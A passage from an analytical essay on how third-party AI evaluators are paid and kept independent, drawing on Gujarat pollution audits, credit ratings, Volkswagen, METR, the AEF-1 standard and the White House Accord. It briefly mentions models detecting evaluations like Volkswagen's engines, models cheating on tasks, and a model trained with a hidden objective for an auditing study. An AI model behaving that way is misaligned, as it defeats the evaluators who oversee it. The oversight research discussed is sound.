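A second experiment by the same team suggests that more checking alone is not enough. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), they arranged for the regulator to inspect a random group of plants more than twice as often. The regulator cited these plants for more violations but found no more of the extreme polluters and imposed no more of the costly penalties. Average emissions did not fall significantly.

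### What could transfer to AI

Central payment would be the easiest change to copy because it needs only a fund and a few large contributors. Developers would no longer control evaluators' fees, but they would still control whether evaluators get access to their models and later jobs from them.

Random assignment works less well with so few participants. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, whereas AI has a handful of leading developers and not many more organisations able to evaluate them. An evaluator would work with the same developers repeatedly, so it would still have a reason to stay on good terms with them. Evaluators also specialise, so a random draw could assign a biosecurity group to look for covert subversion in a coding agent, which it would not be qualified to do. A fund could still choose at random among the groups qualified for a particular question. If only one group qualified,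 the fund could at least appoint it without asking the developer.

Repeat checks also deter falsification less when there are few reports. If inspectors recheck a random fifth of all readings, an auditor who falsifies ten has an 89% chance of having at least one rechecked. At the same rate, an AI evaluator that publishes five reports a year would have a 67% chance of having at least one rechecked that year. But there are few enough AI evaluations that a second team could check part of every report.

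The hardest obstacle is that AI has no settled measure. Two competent teams that sample the same chimney should get similar readings, and a large difference means one of them made a mistake or lied. But METR got three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, without any error or dishonesty, by counting cheating in different ways. If two evaluators had each published a different one of these figures, nobody could have said which evaluator deserved the bonus for accuracy.

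Some parts of an evaluation can be rechecked. A second team can rerun a test on the same checkpoint with the same harness, or read a random sample of the same transcripts. An overseer could also give evaluators a model with a known fault and see which of them find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tried something similar at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had only an ordinary user's access, failed. Such exercises let an overseer score evaluators against a known answer, although an evaluator that finds planted faults may still miss natural ones.

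Gujarat's plants also had reason to care about an honest report, because it went to a regulator that could punish them. Where no authority can act on an AI evaluation, better incentives for evaluators might make reports more truthful without making any model safer.

### Credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but the main American agencies began charging borrowers instead, Moody's in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after Standard & Poor's made the change. While only Moody's charged borrowers, its ratings were higher on average than those of Standard & Poor's. After Standard & Poor's began to charge them too, its ratings rose to about the level of Moody's.

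This is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment, because nobody chose the date of the change at random. But the comparison with Moody's rules out many other explanations, such as a general improvement in borrowers' finances.

The official US inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. One cause was that issuers paid for the ratings, and another was that the agencies underestimated how far house prices could fall. As in AI, a few large customers, in this case banks, brought the agencies much of their work, so losing one was expensive.

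In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to some of these securities. The final law required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first, and the commission never set up the board. Gujarat's remedy could therefore have been used for credit ratings too, but a government has to be willing to impose it on an industry that prefers to choose its own evaluators.

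### Volkswagen

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests because their software detected the test and switched the engine to a cleaner mode. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* reports that the engines returned to normal on the road and emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. This closely resembles evaluation awareness in AI models, except that engineers deliberately programmed the cars' behaviour.

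A small independent study exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, paid West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. In the results, published in 2014, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it.

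The researchers needed cars that anyone could buy or hire and a test that differed from the official one, so they could work without Volkswagen's permission, engineers or money. AI evaluators can test a released product or an open-weight model in the same way, but they need the company's permission to test a model that it uses only internally.

Volkswagen responded to the study by blaming technical problems and recalling cars for a software update that did not solve them. Outsiders had found the evidence, but the company admitted the deception only in September 2015, after regulators, who could block sales, refused to approve its next year's diesels without an explanation.

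### How AI evaluators are paid now

METR gets most of its income from donations and a small part from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It has accepted no money from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. But it accepts a significant amount of free model use from AI companies.

That free use can be worth a lot, since a single study like the Hugging Face investigation can take $400,000 worth of computing credits. Free access to the model under test hardly compromises an evaluator, who needs the model to test it. But METR also uses the free credits for its general research and engineering, which is closer to a gift. If a developer stopped supplying them, METR would have to raise more money or do less.

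METR has still published conclusions that a developer would not have chosen. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The review appeared in November, when, according to KSL, Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public in what might be the largest such sale ever. An evaluator that depended on Anthropic's fees would have had a strong reason to be vaguer. One disagreement doesn't show that METR is free of all influence, since outsiders can't see what it decided to leave out.

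Anthropic also pays the consulting company Accenture for evaluation work, while doing other business with it. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Even if the evaluation fee is small, the conflict of interest could be large, because a harsh report might endanger the rest of the relationship. Koivula and Tlaie note that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. Because of such conflicts, American law has since barred accounting firms from selling most consulting services to the listed companies they audit. The comparison doesn't show that Accenture has softened anything.

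A developer can also pay for the test itself, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's rules

Evaluators have begun to write their own rules on conflicts of interest. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve organisations including METR and Transluce, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. It comes with a checklist that evaluators can publish with their reports. According to AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters.

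The letter itself goes further on some points, saying that AI companies should not own, govern or have other significant business with the organisations embedded with them, and that no payment should depend on the findings. By that standard, Accenture could hardly count as independent of Anthropic. The signatories also want protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding arrangements that let evaluators expect to stay in business after an unflattering report.

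The letter doesn't forbid developers from paying evaluators ordinary fees. A fee that doesn't depend on the evaluator's findings would satisfy its rule on payment. The fee in the $2 million example would also satisfy it, even though the prospect of another contract puts pressure on the evaluator. The demand for secure funding is meant to address this pressure, but the letter doesn't specify who should provide the money.

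### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the Forum's members are much less independent than they claim. He traces their donors and careers, and reports that wealthy people who invest in AI companies also fund charities, that these charities fund evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks whether readers would trust an oil-industry evaluator with similar connections to BP and Shell.

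METR's list of supporters, for example, includes grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. An investor in Anthropic could lose money if METR's findings damaged the company. But Tallinn also signed a public call in 2023 to pause development of the most powerful AI, so any influence he had on METR might well favour alarming conclusions over reassuring ones. Donors who worry about catastrophe may also steer evaluators towards catastrophic risks and away from, say, discrimination or addiction. Bak-Coleman's evidence shows connections but doesn't show that any of them changed a finding.

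He anticipates this answer and replies that independence is partly a matter of perception. He quotes METR's own policy, where the test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. That is a fair test to apply to METR, but reasonable outsiders will reach different conclusions. A donor who also owns shares in a developer has less influence over an evaluator than a developer who pays it directly, especially when the evaluator has many donors.

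People involved in the Forum responded by referring him to AEF-1. He found it worse than he had expected, and Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, lists the gaps:

| What AEF-1 covers | What Bak-Coleman says it misses | His example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time | Recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers | A METR evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job |
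| Control of the evaluator by the company under evaluation | Control by a competitor, although the evaluator must disclose a competitor's shares | Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which now assesses OpenAI |
| Disclosure of relevant conflicts | Some family ties, and donors' stakes in AI companies | An invented evaluator whose sister holds his old shares |

The first gap is the most serious. *PNAS* asks its authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months, and many other journals have similar rules. But someone who left OpenAI on Friday could start evaluating it on Monday and truthfully answer "no" to AEF-1's question. Bak-Coleman also points to a METR researcher who had recently left OpenAI and was credited in a METR report that covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention his former job.

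To METR's credit, it disclosed the job talks even though the checklist didn't ask about them. Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). AEF-1 also has a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, which could cover many of the cases that its specific questions miss, but the evaluator decides what is relevant. Asking every evaluator about the past four years, job talks and close relatives would take almost no effort.

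Disclosure also does not remove the conflict of interest. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let experts with a relevant financial tie discuss a medical guideline but not vote on the recommendations it affects. An AI evaluator could similarly let someone who is negotiating for a job with the developer being evaluated explain technical details but not take part in drawing the conclusions.

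Disclosure rules cannot resolve Bak-Coleman's objection about future access. Evaluators who hope to be invited back have this conflict of interest in every evaluation, and so do all their colleagues. The Forum would need the developers' cooperation to remove it, for example through contracts that guarantee several years of access regardless of the first report's findings.

He is also right that few people can be entirely free of such ties. The people who understand frontier models best have often worked for a company that builds them, and banning them all would make evaluators less able to detect problems. A waiting period before they evaluate a former employer would exclude much less expertise.

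### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which would then choose and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated this contribution at $10 million to $50 million per company in 2025. Even $10 million would cover the computing credits for 25 investigations the size of METR's work on Hugging Face.

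An independent non-profit would run the fund, and evaluators would rotate between companies after a set period. Evaluators would also have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face penalties. This arrangement copies the first two changes in Gujarat fairly closely, apart from the random draw.

If contributions are tied to spending, a company can't reduce its payment because it disliked a report, but it can still leave if membership is voluntary. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, should start the fund with its members' money. That would be quick, but it would give the developers a large say in the fund's first rules, including who counts as a qualified evaluator.

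The Frontier Model Forum has been cautious about outside evaluation. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) says such assessments can add independence and expertise, but describes them as something the Forum's members do "where appropriate". A fund would have more influence if it could decide when an assessment was appropriate.

*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* also proposes that no evaluator should depend on any one funder and that AI companies should hold no seats on an evaluator's board. It would extend outside testing to every benchmark score in a launch announcement, not just the safety results. Outside testers, rather than the developer, would then choose the harness, prompt and number of runs. This testing would be much cheaper than an embedded evaluation, because most benchmarks need access only to the finished model.

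### Government institutes

A government can pay evaluators from taxes, so developers can't threaten their budget. The UK set aside £100 million in 2023 for the task force that became AISI. However, AISI is not a regulator and relies on developers' voluntary cooperation to test models before release, so a developer that disliked its findings could refuse it access to the next model.

Governments also have their own interests. In 2025 the UK signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to explore the use of their AI in public services. Ministers who hope for investment from a company may not welcome a report that its newest model is dangerous. Civil servants with secure jobs can resist this pressure better than a small contractor, but a law that guaranteed the institute's access and its right to publish would protect them more.

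The European Union has the legal powers that AISI lacks. Its AI Office buys some of its technical advice from METR, which gives METR income from a customer that doesn't sell models. The EU also has to decide who is fit to test models under its rules. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about the qualifications and independence such evaluators should have.

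### Graded audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for outside auditors to examine whole companies, including their security, internal use of AI and decision-making. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which show how much an audit's conclusions depend on trusting the company.

AAL-1 corresponds to the best practice as of January 2026, and they recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. They want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. At that level, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, the highest level, auditors could rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter.

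The levels would discourage a company from presenting a week of tests on a finished product as a full audit. But they measure how much an audit can establish, and an auditor with excellent access could still fear losing its next contract. Brundage and colleagues therefore also propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms that make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. People who move between AI companies and auditors would have to wait before working on an audit. This would close the gap in AEF-1 that Bak-Coleman considers most obvious.

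They call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the company under audit, but don't settle who should pay instead. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in 2002, after Enron's collapse, to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Listed companies still choose and pay their auditors, but a lenient auditor now risks a penalty from the board. An AI version could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and could repeat parts of the auditor's work as the inspectors in Gujarat did.

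Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations such as METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would get more work if companies adopted the plan. But the contributors also ask for an overseer that could put those organisations out of business, which makes the plan look less self-serving.

An audit can also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to come with a list of the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse when one of them no longer holds. A developer would then need a new audit after a major change, which is good for safety but gives the auditor even more reason to want to be rehired.

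### Audit laws and the White House Accord

Lawmakers in Illinois (SB 315), California (SB 813 and AB 1405) and Congress (the proposed FRONTIER Act) have considered outside audits. The effect of such a law depends more on who appoints and pays the auditor than on whether it requires an audit. In Gujarat, for example, most audits were wrong even though they were already compulsory.

California's SB 813, as its sponsor introduced it in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. A developer with a certificate would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries. The attorney general could have kept certifiers in check by withdrawing their approval. But developers could have chosen any approved organisation, and certifiers competing for their business would have had a reason to be lenient, much as credit rating agencies did. The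 legal protection would have made a lenient certifier's mistakes more harmful, because victims would have found it harder to win compensation.

The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency and allowed anyone to report an enrolled auditor for misconduct. A public register makes an auditor's record easier to trace, but doesn't change who hires the auditor. Neither Californian bill became law in 2025.

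A law can also fail because companies decide that it doesn't apply to them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of automated hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change what employers did. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The law let employers decide whether their software played a big enough part in hiring to need an audit. A law on frontier AI could have the same weakness if it let developers decide whether their models were dangerous enough to be covered.

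In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The Accord is voluntary, and NDTV Profit described it as legally unenforceable. CNBC reported in October that it was still unclear who would fund the evaluators, how much access they would have and to whom they would report.

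The table compares the Accord with the other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | Who can act on a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The state regulator |
| Gujarat, experiment | A random draw | A central pool | The state regulator |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | METR's donors | Anthropic |
| Pooled fund | The fund | Developers together | The developer, unless a law adds someone |
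| AISI | The UK government, if the developer agrees | Taxpayers | The developer |
| White House Accord | The developer | Unsettled | The developer |

Under the Accord, a company could claim to have kept its promise whether it hired METR on generous terms or a consulting firm that also sells the company's products. Public pressure may push companies towards the stricter choice while public attention lasts. The signatories could strengthen the pledge without waiting for Congress by letting an outside body choose their evaluators and paying for the work in advance.
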